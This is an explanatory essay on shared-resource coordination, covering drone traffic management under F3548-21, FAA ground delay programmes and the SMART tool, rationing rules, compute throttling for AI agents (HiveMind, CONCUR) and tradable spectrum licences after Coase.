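The method works best when plans change slowly. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Jessen (2025) simulated what happens when they all change together. Two suppliers manage 40 planned flights over a city. The authorities then close some airspace, perhaps for an official visit. The closure affects all 40 flights, so the suppliers have to replan them at about the same time. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air can no longer keep to its plan and has 60 seconds to get a new one accepted. If it can't, it must declare an emergency procedure, which may mean ending the flight early.

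The simulated suppliers followed F3548-21. If a nearby plan changed during a check, they restarted the check, up to five times per flight. Jessen varied how quickly the 40 new plans arrived and measured how long the slowest 5% of checks took. When the plans arrived over 30 seconds, these checks took nearly 30 seconds. Checking for conflicts could therefore take up half of the airborne drone's minute, and its operator would still need time to work out a route, approve it and send it to the aircraft.

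A simple calculation, not part of Jessen's study, shows how repeated checks become a problem. Suppose nearby plans change at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and a check takes τ seconds. The result is valid only if no plan changes during the check, which has probability e^(−λτ). Forty plans in 30 seconds give λ = 1.33. If a check takes half a second, its result stays valid 51% of the time, and about 3% of plans fail all five tries. If the same 40 plans arrive in ten seconds, λ = 4. The result then stays valid only 14% of the time, and about 48% of plans fail all five tries, more than fifteen times as many as before.

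The calculation is too pessimistic in one way. A check becomes invalid only when somebody else's plan is accepted, so if many checks fail, fewer plans are accepted and fewer other checks become invalid. The network keeps accepting plans, although an unlucky plan may keep failing its checks. But the assumed half second is optimistic compared with the simulation. If five tries took nearly 30 seconds, each took about six seconds, or longer if there were fewer tries. Faster software might therefore remove much of the delay that Jessen found.

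Connection speed also affects which flights are accepted. Jessen followed one flight managed by the first supplier. When both suppliers had equally fast connections to the directory, their software always rejected the flight because other plans were entered first. As Jessen slowed the second supplier's connection, the flight became more likely to be accepted. A supplier could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its computers closer to the directory, and an attacker could deny a supplier access by slowing its connection.

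By this formula, at λ = 4, a supplier that needs half a second has a 14% chance of succeeding on each try, while a competitor that needs a quarter of a second has a 37% chance. The slower supplier fails all five tries 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the faster one. First come, first served therefore favours whoever has the better connection in a busy period. F3548-21 sets no fairness requirements and only makes suppliers record data that could inform later rules. According to Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, an interview with a co-chair of the group responsible for the standard, there was not yet enough data to decide what would be fair.

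Jessen concludes that the network needs a way to order submissions or prioritize urgent ones. For instance, a drone already in the air could go ahead of flights still on the ground. The simulation ran only two suppliers and one copy of the directory on a single machine, so its exact times are a poor guide to those of a real network. But the underlying problem comes from the protocol, and its developers are working on it. In 2026, InterUSS was running load tests and investigating a new way for copies of the directory to agree on changes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability*.

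Ordinary traffic is still far below these levels. CANSO puts American operations at about 5,000 flights a day, or an average of one every 17 seconds nationwide. Even if all of them flew over one suburb, about 97% of half-second checks would still be valid when they finished. The danger comes from events that make everyone replan at once, such as a storm or a sudden closure. AI agents would face the same kind of event whenever a shared service failed and they all looked for a replacement at the same time.

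### The Dallas network

In 2023, drone companies asked the FAA to put traffic management into practice, and North Texas became the first site. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the international aviation body, describes how the system works. Service suppliers sign a common data-sharing agreement. Each signatory has a seat on an operations committee and a technology committee, which the FAA and NASA attend as observers. A new supplier has to show in simulations that its software works with everyone else's. The FAA separately reviews the supplier and, if satisfied, issues a letter of acceptance. Operators can then count the service as a safety measure when they apply for permission to fly drones beyond their own sight.

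Manna and Wing made the first commercial flights under the system on 25 June 2024, with ANRA as Manna's supplier. Wing and Zipline received letters of acceptance the following month. By June 2025, twelve suppliers had signed the agreement, and the service had spread to Arkansas, New York, North Carolina and Utah.

The best figures on shared airspace come from Flytrex. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites near Dallas in January and February 2026. Both companies flew on 30 of the 31 active days. At one site, Wing's base was only 1.36 miles (2.2 km) from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Flytrex reports that the system resolved every potential overlap and that no conflicts occurred.

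This is good evidence that competitors can run the protocol every day, but weaker evidence of safety. The directory refuses a plan if its supplier hasn't seen all the neighbouring plans, so a record of no conflicting plans mostly shows that the suppliers followed the procedure. The figures also don't show how many flights would have overlapped without the protocol. Even if the 8,000 flights also had no collisions or near misses, that would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700 flights.

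Traffic was also light, averaging about 130 flights per site per day (8,000 flights over 31 days at two sites). Over a ten-hour day, that is one flight every four or five minutes, so two suppliers would rarely submit plans in the same second. The Dallas record therefore doesn't contradict Jessen's simulation, which deals with much heavier traffic.

Failures at individual suppliers have caused more trouble than crowding. Butterworth-Hayes reports no major safety incidents in the first year, but a few times a system failure at a supplier in the qualification stage stopped others from getting new flights approved. Such a failure is likely to block others under the protocol because a supplier can't compare its plan with a neighbour's blocks if the neighbour's computers don't respond. Waiting is the safe response, but it lets one company's fault ground another's drones. Industry participants say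 such failures were very rare and the companies fixed them quickly.

Running the agreement has also taken more work than the companies expected. Newcomers without a background in aviation interpreted some rules differently, so the committees had to keep revising them, and each revision takes 90 days. New suppliers have 60 days to complete the entry process, plus an automatic 30-day extension, and some still missed the deadline. Firms that want their AI agents to exchange plans will probably face similar delays. Agreeing on what the messages mean and who may join could well take longer than writing the software.

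### The rules in the United States and Europe

The American network still runs on a voluntary agreement and individual permissions. The FAA proposed permanent rules in August 2025. Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and Part 146 would regulate third-party service suppliers. According to CANSO, the proposal would also require drones over populated areas to check their flight plans against each other's.

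The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for issuing the final Part 108 rule. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since 10 July. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that an industry association urged the government to publish both parts. The main public dispute is about right of way between drones and crewed aircraft, not about the exchange of plans.

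Europe wrote its rules first but has fewer flights. The main regulation for its system, U-space, dates from 2021. Certified suppliers serve operators inside airspace that a country has designated. A country may also appoint a single provider of common information, usually its air traffic control organisation. That provider may not also be a supplier. The European Union's aviation safety agency issued its first supplier certificate only in 2025, to ANRA, and CANSO reports that Europe still has no designated U-space.

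In the same article, Wing's head of traffic management argues that Europe's top-down approach sometimes solves problems that don't exist. Wing benefits from lighter rules, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but the difference in results is large. The American system supported 500,000 flights in the first five months of 2026. However, it had an advantage that other countries may lack, because several companies already wanted to fly over the same city and each needed the FAA's permission. That gave them a strong reason to agree on a common system, which the FAA could then judge.

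### One central service or many suppliers

FLARM, a Swiss company that makes collision-avoidance equipment for aircraft, argues in *Why a federated U-space architecture may be a bad idea* that approving flights is easy with one central database and much harder when many companies share the job. If a supplier loses its connection, the others must either ignore its flights or wait. Two suppliers might approve conflicting plans at the same moment, and then somebody has to decide which one to withdraw. It also gets harder to tell whether everyone is following the rules as the number of suppliers grows. FLARM fears that the complexity will drive out small companies, the opposite of what the federated design was supposed to achieve.

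FLARM compares the system to email, which is also federated. Email works because only two servers have to agree on each message and nothing is urgent, so a server that can't deliver a message tries again later. But email has been very hard to improve, because a new feature is of little use until most providers adopt it.

FLARM proposes that a single service handle only airspace reservations, while competing suppliers do the rest. The company sells aviation technology, so it may have a commercial interest in which design regulators choose, but readers can check its arguments against the protocol and the experience in Dallas.

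F3548-21 largely resolves the problem of conflicting approvals. Its version numbers stop two suppliers from unknowingly filing overlapping plans, as long as both compare the blocks correctly. The protocol already centralises the decision on which plan came first, which is the step that most needs centralising. The other objections are stronger. Supplier failures in Dallas did block other companies' flights, as FLARM predicted, and Jessen's simulation showed the repeated checks that come from splitting the work between suppliers and a directory.

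Defenders of the federated design have given two main reasons for it. One, from Wing's interview with Glasgow, is that a single provider would find it very hard to serve every kind of drone well, so specialised suppliers should share the airspace. That is a good argument against having one supplier for everything, but FLARM's proposal would also keep specialised suppliers.

The better reply is that several organisations could run the central directory together. Rios (2024), in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, a NASA memorandum, explains that the designers wanted this to make the directory more robust and to avoid having to "pick a winner". Each organisation runs its own copy, and the copies stay synchronised, so a supplier can use any of them. The United States had not fully reached that stage by September 2025, when its paper to ICAO still listed shared hosting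 among the capabilities to be added.

The two designs are more similar than the argument makes them seem, because both have a common register that accepts or refuses each plan. In FLARM's version, the register would also hold the exact blocks and compare them itself. That would remove the repeated checks and catch a supplier whose software compares plans badly, but it would also put every company's flight plans in one place and make all the companies depend on one service. First come, first served would still be unfair, because the supplier with the faster connection would reach the register first.

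On technical grounds, FLARM's version seems better for crowded airspace. The federated version was easier to start because the companies didn't have to agree on an owner or wait for the government to build anything. The choice for AI agents will probably depend on the same considerations. A central register is simpler if the firms already trust some institution, such as a stock exchange or a port authority, with their plans. Otherwise, a directory that holds only rough entries would let them disclose less.

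### Agents of rival firms

Rios suggests that anyone adapting a discovery service for another purpose ask which resource needs arbitration between independent systems, what participants must be able to discover about it, and which qualities of the service matter most. Many resources don't need such arbitration because they already have an owner who can take bookings. For example, rival travel agents can avoid booking the same hotel room without exchanging plans, because the hotel sells each room once.

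The method is more useful where several firms control parts of a connected system. Suppose a bank can send payments by two routes, a main one run by firm A and a backup run by firm B. Each firm has an AI agent that schedules maintenance. If A's agent takes the main route down from 02:00 to 02:40 and B's agent takes the backup down from 02:30 to 03:00, payments stop for ten minutes, although neither outage alone would have done harm.

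With a directory, A's agent would submit its plan as a block stating that the main route may be unavailable from 02:00 to 02:40. The directory would show that B has a plan for a related route. A's agent would fetch B's block, move its own work to 01:40 and submit the new plan with the version number of B's plan. If B had changed its plan in the meantime, the directory would reject A's submission and A's agent would check again. B would learn when A's route might be down, but would see none of A's code, customer data or reasons for the work. Consistency would matter most, because a delayed maintenance job does little harm, while accepting two conflicting plans could stop payments.

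The firms need a common map for this to work. Drone services all use latitude, longitude and height, so software can find overlapping blocks by geometry. But Firms A and B would first have to agree on a list of routes and on which routes back each other up. If two such routes depended on the same login system without the firms knowing, the check would miss a conflict there.

Agents also have to know in advance what they will use. A delivery drone's route is usually settled before take-off, but an agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the last. It can reserve everything it might need, which blocks others from resources it may never use, or revise its plan as it goes. Each revision can invalidate the checks other agents are running against their own plans. If 100 agents with related plans each revise them every ten seconds, the revision rate λ is 10 per second,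 and fewer than 1% of half-second checks are still valid when they finish. If they revise every ten minutes, 92% are. Exchanging plans therefore suits maintenance windows, large computing jobs and deliveries much better than an agent's individual calls to online services.

Some plans are too sensitive to share even as blocks. If an agent announced when it would make a large purchase, competitors could buy first. Announcing planned prices might break competition law. A directory can hide the reasons for a plan, but rivals still have to know what to avoid, so the method works only where that knowledge is fairly harmless.

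The firms also need someone to decide who may join and to test their software. In Dallas, the companies did much of this themselves, but they needed the FAA's approval to fly. Firms under a common regulator, such as banks, could copy the arrangement fairly closely. Others could sign a contract under which a firm that broke the rules would lose access to the shared system. On the open web, an agent's owner could ignore the directory, and the protection would shrink quickly as more owners did so.

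Reservations need some limit as well. An operator in Dallas has little reason to file more plans than it has drones to fly, but an AI agent could file thousands with almost no effort and cancel most of them later. If the blocks were free and always went to the first plan filed, the firm that filed the most would get the best times, and careful firms would soon have to file extra plans too.

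## Rationing when demand exceeds capacity

Free reservations do little harm while there is room for everyone. Once demand exceeds capacity, some users have to wait, and there has to be a rule for deciding which ones. Airlines and the FAA have decades of practice at this. Their method also removed the good reasons airlines once had to hide cancellations and delays from the FAA.

### Waiting on the ground

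Fog, storms or a closed runway can halve the number of aircraft an airport can land in an hour. If all the flights still left on time, they would have to circle near the airport, burning fuel and taking up controllers' attention. The FAA therefore holds flights at their departure airports, which it calls a ground delay programme.

The FAA's command centre forecasts how many arrivals the airport can accept each hour. It creates arrival slots at that rate and assigns them in the order the flights were originally due, a rule called ration by schedule. It then sets each flight's take-off time by subtracting the flying time from its slot. An airline may swap its own flights among its slots, for instance to protect one with many connecting passengers. Finally, a step called compression moves flights earlier to fill the gaps left by cancelled or late flights.

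Suppose three airlines, A, B and C, have six flights between them due to land five minutes apart, and bad weather limits the airport to one landing every ten minutes. Airline A then cancels its second flight, A2.

| Flight | Originally due | Slot at half capacity | Slot after A2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 08:00 | 08:00 | 08:00 |
| B1 | 08:05 | 08:10 | 08:10 |
| A2 | 08:10 | 08:20 | cancelled |
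| C1 | 08:15 | 08:30 | 08:20 |
| B2 | 08:20 | 08:40 | 08:40 |
| A3 | 08:25 | 08:50 | 08:30 |

The 08:20 slot still belongs to airline A, but A3 can't arrive before 08:25. Compression therefore gives the slot to C1, the next flight that can use it, and A receives C1's 08:30 slot in exchange. A3 moves into that slot, C1 lands ten minutes earlier, and no flight lands later than before. If A had not reported its cancellation, the 08:20 slot would have gone unused and A3 would have landed 20 minutes later, at 08:50. An airline with no later flight would neither gain nor lose by reporting a cancellation.

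Airline B might object that A3 was due after B2 and now lands ten minutes before it. The incentive depends on allowing this. Until the late 1990s, the FAA ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival times, so a cancellation moved every flight behind it up one place. Under that rule, B2 would have taken the 08:30 slot and A3 would have landed at 08:40.

The old rule penalized reported delays more heavily. If a fault delayed A2 until at least 08:25 and A reported it, A2 would have dropped behind C1 and B2 and landed at 08:40. Under the present rule, C1 takes the 08:20 slot and A2 takes C1's slot at 08:30. Airlines learned to withhold bad news under the old rule, so the FAA planned with wrong information.

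With ground delay, the FAA has to decide whether to hold a three-hour flight at least three hours before it would land, without knowing whether the fog will have cleared by then. No ordering rule can fix this. If the fog clears early, landing slots go unused because the aircraft that could fill them are still on the ground far away. The FAA often exempts long flights for this reason, so shorter ones absorb more of the delay.

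The method also depends on a timetable that airlines published long before anyone knew about the fog, so an airline can't improve its place on the day by adding flights.

### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The FAA hopes to spot shortages earlier with Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI planning tool that it introduced around Washington on 21 September 2026. The developer, Air Space Intelligence, has an $875 million contract, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Alaska Airlines' dispatchers were sceptical at first of the technology, which the airline describes as a decision-making aid. Some outsiders doubt that a system for helping dispatchers can scale to all of American airspace.

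The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer alongside existing systems. SMART uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data to predict traffic and find conflicts before flights depart. It then suggests routes and departure times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

Several people review a recommendation before it affects a flight. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

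By 10 November, when the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres, the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in 50 days. That is three or four flights a day at three airports that together handle well over a thousand. The FAA reports average savings of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per rerouted flight, which adds up to 30 hours saved. These averages exclude any delay or benefit to other flights.

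Airlines and politicians objected to how fast the FAA moved. Days before the launch, airlines still couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises a Politico report. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked for a pause (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). One of them was Don Beyer, although a talk with the head of the FAA a few days earlier had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

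In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and said they had heard that front-line staff received a few days' notice or none. They warned of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it.

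On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive proof that SMART had been properly validated (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout, but the FAA went national after 50 days. They also asked what would keep traffic moving if the software failed. A telecommunications failure had halted flights nationwide on 13 November. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

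That separation limits the harm from a bad recommendation, but it doesn't provide the requested evidence. Human review protects against errors only if reviewers have enough time and information to disagree. The FAA could help settle the matter by publishing how often local managers reject recommendations and what happens to traffic when they do.

### Four ways to decide who waits

Drone deliveries and AI agents have no timetable set before the shortage, so they need another rationing rule. The usual options are first filed, first served; priority classes; lotteries; and prices.

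Suppose two drone operators want the same airspace at noon. A surveyor filed last week for a flight worth £20, and could fly just as well at one o'clock. A courier files at 11:45 with a delivery worth £500 if it leaves at noon and nothing if it leaves later. A first-come, first-served rule gives the surveyor the noon slot, which produces £20 of value. Sending the courier at noon and the surveyor an hour later would produce £520. A lottery would produce each result half the time, for an average of £270.

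Priority classes achieve the £520 result if the courier belongs in a higher class and someone has classified both flights correctly. Pricing achieves it without classification, because the surveyor would pay nothing to avoid the wait, so even a small bid would win the courier the slot. But bids reflect wealth as well as need, so a mountain rescue team with a small budget could lose to a restaurant chain. This is one reason regulators usually give emergency flights priority, however they ration the remaining slots.

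First filed, first served is appealing largely because it needs only a clock. But it favours faster connections in busy periods, as the Dallas protocol showed. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks, 2021) adds several more serious objections, based on economic theory and interviews with ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies.

Their main objection is that free, cancellable reservations encourage hoarding. Limits on reservations or cancellations might help but can cause other problems. Even honest operators get poor results, because the rule doesn't account for differences in flights' needs. For example, a surveyor with a flexible schedule can unknowingly block an urgent delivery.

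Some interviewees considered the first-come, first-served rule fair because everyone has the same chance to be first. That seems doubtful when some businesses can plan much further ahead than others. A wedding photographer knows the date months in advance, but a restaurant doesn't know who will order lunch.

Seuken and colleagues think regulators are making a mistake by proposing to collect data, watch for gaming and then adjust the rules. Their comparison with school admissions makes a good case. In some cities, parents learned to put a school first only if it was attractive and likely to accept their child. The records then showed most children getting their "first choice", although many parents had not listed the school they really wanted. Drone records could mislead in the same way, since a cancelled reservation looks much the same whether the operator's customer changed plans or the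 operator never meant to fly.

An operator might also pretend to be several operators, which matters most in lotteries. If ten operators each enter once for a single slot, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters under ten names, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%, and each other operator's falls to about 5%. An operator might also take needless detours just to keep a competitor out of the air. Seuken and colleagues cite research on similar behaviour in crewed aviation.

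These arguments are about operators' incentives, and Seuken and colleagues made them when the airspace was not congested. They can't yet be tested on the Dallas network because its traffic is too light for operators to benefit from hoarding.

### First filed against a lottery

CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by a nonprofit research organisation, provides the best direct comparison of two of these rules. CNA gave each drone flight one of four priority levels. From lowest to highest, these were package delivery, routine infrastructure inspection, time-sensitive work such as monitoring an oil spill, and emergencies such as search and rescue. Flights at a higher level always took precedence, and CNA compared the two rules for flights at the same level.

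Under the first-filed rule, the system approved flights in the order they were filed and delayed any flight that conflicted with an earlier one. Under the lottery, it collected all the flights for each hour and put them in random order shortly before the hour began. It scheduled them in that order, delayed those that conflicted, and moved any that didn't fit to the next hour. A flight filed in the same hour as its planned departure also had to wait for the next hour.

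In July 2025, CNA and its partners tested the rules at a rocket range near Fairbanks, Alaska. Each scenario had 15 flights for three pilots to fly and five simulated flights. Without priorities, flights left an average of 31.8 minutes late. With priorities and two temporary airspace closures, the average delay was 24 minutes under the first-filed rule and 15 under the lottery.

These delay results are inconclusive, even though the lottery's delays look clearly lower. One flight's 130-minute delay accounted for more than a quarter of the first-filed total. When CNA divided the longer missions into three blocks of airspace, as the Dallas suppliers can, the average delay was 13.8 minutes under both rules. Each figure also comes from a single run, and rain forced the team to do one of the runs indoors without aircraft.

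Operators also waited longer to learn their final departure time under the lottery than under the first-filed rule. The average time from filing to the last change rose from about 12 minutes to 36 with undivided missions, and from 9 to 39 with divided ones. The pilots still preferred the lottery because changes came at expected times, once an hour. Under the first-filed rule, a higher-priority flight could displace theirs minutes before take-off.

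CNA simulated days with 50, 100 and 250 flights to test crowded airspace, running each scenario 50 times at each density. At 250 flights, adding priorities to the first-filed rule cut cancellations among high-priority flights by 91%. Across all flights, however, it raised the cancellation rate by 16% and lowered the replanning rate by 20%. Low-priority deliveries made up 232 of the 250 flights, so they accounted for almost all of the added cancellations.

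Switching from the first-filed rule to the lottery then cut the cancellation rate by 84% and raised the replanning rate by 86%. If 125 of the 250 flights would otherwise have been cancelled, an 84% cut would leave about 20. CNA attributes the improvement to fewer chain reactions. Under the first-filed rule, an urgent flight can displace a delivery, which moves to a later time and conflicts with another delivery, and so on. The lottery settles the whole hour's schedule at once and then protects it from later filings.

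Whether a delay is much better than a cancellation depends on the flight. An extra hour may not matter to a surveyor, but it ruins a hot meal. The lottery also delays emergency flights. In the simulations, these were filed 15 minutes before departure. If they are equally likely to leave at any minute of the hour, three quarters of them are filed in the same hour as their departure and have to wait for the next hour. By this calculation, those flights wait about 22 minutes on average, not counting any delay from conflicts. CNA sensibly suggests studying a hybrid that schedules emergencies immediately and uses the lottery for the rest.

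The simulated system could only delay flights, while real suppliers might also reroute them or separate them by height, so the airspace probably fills up sooner in the simulation than it would in practice. The comparison between the two rules is more useful than CNA's estimate that the test area could handle between 100 and 250 flights a day.

### Who checks that a flight is urgent?

In CNA's scheme, operators declare their own priority. If they falsely declared a tenth of the 232 low-priority deliveries to be emergencies, the top level would grow from 8 flights to 31, and about three quarters of those would not be emergencies. The real emergencies would then compete with the false ones under whichever rule applied within that level.

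The Alaska trial showed how easily this can start, even among a few cooperative pilots with no money at stake. CNA mentions that participants who were short of time changed a flight's priority to "emergency" so they could fly immediately. On the last day, the team let the pilots choose their own filing and departure times, and all of them tried to fly as early as possible. Higher-priority flights kept displacing the commercial pilot's deliveries, and the pilot eventually combined several into one flight that went outside the approved airspace.

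A regulator can reserve the emergency level for registered police, fire and rescue services, whose status is easy to check. Checking whether one company's delivery is more urgent than another's is much harder. The regulator could charge for urgent flights, or give each operator a fixed number of them a month. An operator that used up its allowance on routine deliveries would have none left for urgent ones.

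### Holding back AI agents

Computing capacity for AI agents raises the same problem. It runs short at particular moments, unused capacity can't be saved, and a job that fails halfway wastes the work already done. Two systems from 2026 test whether holding agents back helps when they all share a goal.

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents that shared one account with an AI provider, as they report in *HIVEMIND* (2026). Three agents stopped when their connections failed, after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn, and Agyemang and colleagues believe that starting them five seconds apart would have kept all 11 running.

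HiveMind is a program that runs between the agents and the provider, so the agents need no changes. It caps the number of requests in progress and tracks the provider's rate limits. If responses slow down or errors appear, it halves the cap, then raises it gradually once the service recovers. If at least half of 20 recent requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then sends one as a test. It also gives each agent a token budget, orders waiting tasks by priority, and resends failed requests.

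Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with 5 to 50 agents, mostly on a simulated provider. With five agents, all succeeded with or without HiveMind. With ten or more, between 73% and 100% of agents failed without it, and between 0% and 18% failed with it. In the 11-agent case, nine agents failed with only the cap switched on, seven failed with everything except retries, and none failed with the full system. The researchers had expected the cap to contribute the most.

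These results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't handle, so a program that caught errors and tried again was bound to help them. A fairer comparison would have used agents that retry on their own. Agyemang and colleagues argue that such retries would arrive together and overload the provider again, which is roughly what happened at GitHub in August, but their experiments don't test this. Results also vary a good deal between runs: with the full system, two of the 11 agents failed in the main test and none in the repeat. On two real model servers, no agents failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves.

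*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of active agents instead of the number of requests. The scarce resource is the fast memory on the processors that run the model. It holds a cache of what the model has already computed from each agent's text, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. The cache grows as an agent works. While an agent waits for a tool, the server may delete its cache to make room for another agent, and then has to rebuild it when the first agent returns.

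Too many agents slow everything down because the server spends much of its time rebuilding. In one run Chen and colleagues measured, rebuilding took 49% of the total time, although the memory was nearly full throughout.

CONCUR tracks how full the cache is and how often requested data is already there (the hit rate). If the cache is less than 20% full, CONCUR admits two more agents. If it is more than 50% full and the hit rate is below 20%, CONCUR halves the number of active agents. Otherwise it changes nothing. It pauses agents only between steps and keeps their state, so they don't have to start again.

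In the best case, CONCUR finished a batch of 256 in 362 seconds instead of 1,480, about four times as fast. With a larger model, it was 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. A fixed cap on requests sometimes slowed the work, taking 2,049 seconds on the same batch. In a separate test, fixed caps on agents were also slower than CONCUR, because the right number of agents changes as their caches grow.

But CONCUR needs careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues raised the upper threshold from 50% to 80%, the run time rose from 362 seconds to 1,898, longer than with no control. All the tests used batch jobs, where no user is waiting for an answer and only the total time matters.

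HiveMind and CONCUR apply the reasoning behind ground delays to agents: holding an agent before it starts a step wastes less work than letting it fail or lose its cache halfway. Both lack the usable capacity forecast that aviation has, so HiveMind compensates with retries and CONCUR with a changing limit. Neither needs to forecast much, because it can correct a bad guess within seconds.

### Agents with rival owners

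HiveMind and CONCUR each manage agents that belong to a single owner, who wants the whole batch finished and doesn't much mind which agent waits. If the agents belonged to competing firms, each firm would care a great deal about which ones waited.

HiveMind's queue would be easy to exploit. It sorts tasks by four priority levels, from critical to low, set when the task is submitted. A firm that labelled everything critical would get ahead of honest firms, which would soon do the same. Once every task was marked critical, the queue would sort by its second criterion, putting tasks expected to use the fewest tokens first. Firms would then have reason to split large jobs into small ones. They could also bypass HiveMind by contacting the provider directly, so the provider would have to run the queue.

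CONCUR measures the cache directly instead of relying on reports from agents, which makes its measure of total load harder to manipulate. But it has no fair way to choose which firm's agents to pause. A firm might also keep otherwise idle agents active to hold their places, much as a drone operator might hoard airspace.

Ration by schedule suggests a better arrangement. Suppose a provider can run 100 agents at once and has sold 50 places to firm A, 30 to B and 20 to C. A fault halves its capacity, so it cuts the firms to 25, 15 and 10 places. Each firm then chooses which of its own agents to run, as an airline chooses among its own flights. If A calls all its agents critical, B and C lose nothing, because A's labels only affect A's own queue. The provider therefore doesn't have to judge whose work is more urgent.

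An equivalent of compression would reassign unused places. If A needs only 15 places this hour, B can move ten jobs forward from the next hour and give A the ten later places they vacate. B's jobs finish sooner, and A has a reason to report its spare capacity promptly. The exchange is harder than in aviation because jobs vary in length and nobody knows exactly when an agent will finish.

With fixed shares, however, C can't get 20 places just by claiming an emergency, even when the emergency is real. The provider could sell extra places at a higher price or give each firm a small monthly allowance of urgent claims. Either would discourage false claims, but an allowance works only if a firm can't collect several by opening more accounts.

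The shares need a basis that firms can't inflate cheaply. If the provider based them on past use, firms would run pointless jobs to protect their shares, as airlines have flown nearly empty aircraft to keep their slots at busy airports. If the provider let firms declare their own needs, they would overstate them. Paid contracts signed before the shortage are the closest equivalent to the airlines' timetable, because a firm that reserves too much has to pay for it.

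## Exclusive spectrum licences, auctions and trade

A firm that has paid for more computing than it needs could sell the surplus to a firm that has run short, provided the right to use it is clear enough for the buyer to rely on. Radio regulators have created such rights for mobile phone networks, though they have found defining the rights harder than selling them.

### What a licence grants

A spectrum licence lets its holder transmit on stated frequencies, in a stated area, for a limited period. It caps the power of the transmitters and usually also the signal that may spill into neighbouring areas and frequencies. In return, the holder gets protection from harmful interference. *Unlocking Spectrum Value through Improved Allocation, Assignment, and Adjudication of Spectrum Rights* (de Vries and Weiser, 2014) points out that this protection is narrower than it seems. Under the rules of America's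 Federal Communications Commission (FCC), interference is harmful only if it endangers navigation or another safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a permitted service, and the holder has to tolerate anything milder.

Licences differ greatly in what else they prescribe. An American television licence of 1970 specified the service (video), the technical format (which dated from 1941), the source of income (advertising, not subscriptions), and the position and height of the transmitter. An owner could sell the station, but the buyer couldn't use its 6 megahertz (MHz) of bandwidth for telephone calls. The "flexible-use" licences behind today's mobile networks set the boundaries in frequency and area, and let the holder choose the technology, services and mast sites. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) treats these licences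 as effectively property. American law still doesn't allow anyone to own the airwaves, and the FCC could in theory take the flexibility back.

### Coase's argument for tradable rights

For decades, the FCC chose broadcasters by comparing applicants at hearings. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that only a fixed number of stations could operate without interfering with one another, so the government had to control who used the airwaves. The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article, observing that land and labour are also scarce and that markets allocate them. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) quotes the article at length and with approval.

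Coase separated two decisions that the FCC made together: what a licence allows, and who gets it. The government has to settle the initial rights, but it can auction them, as the law student Leo Herzel had proposed in 1951. Holders can then rearrange the rights by trade, and each knows more about the value of its own frequencies than an agency could learn. They would accept some interference because it is a by-product of useful broadcasts, and Coase wrote that the aim "should be to maximize output."

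Suppose a broadcaster and a taxi firm use neighbouring frequencies. A stronger transmitter would earn the broadcaster £100,000 more a year but lose the taxi firm calls worth £60,000. Better filters in the taxis' radios would prevent that loss and cost £30,000 a year. The best outcome is to use both, which leaves the two firms £70,000 a year better off between them.

If the taxi firm has the right to a quiet channel, the broadcaster can pay it £50,000 a year to accept the stronger signal and fit the filters. If the broadcaster has the right to transmit at higher power, the taxi firm fits the filters at its own expense, because losing the calls would cost more. The firms end up with the same equipment either way, and the initial right affects only who pays.

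Now suppose that reaching and policing a deal costs £80,000 a year in lawyers and engineers. If the taxi firm holds the right, a deal would cost more than the £70,000 it gains, so the broadcaster stays at low power and that gain is lost. If the broadcaster holds the right, the best outcome still happens, without a deal. When bargaining is this expensive, the outcome depends on who is given the right initially.

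An agency that knew all these figures could order the right equipment, but a two-year inquiry to learn them would cost the firms £140,000 in lost gains. Coase wanted economists to compare the costs of both systems, and he expected trade to do better in most cases. He also admitted that negotiations among large numbers of people could become practically impossible. In 1965, H. H. Goldin, an FCC official, used that admission to argue that prices could never allocate frequencies with hundreds of licensees and millions of listeners involved.

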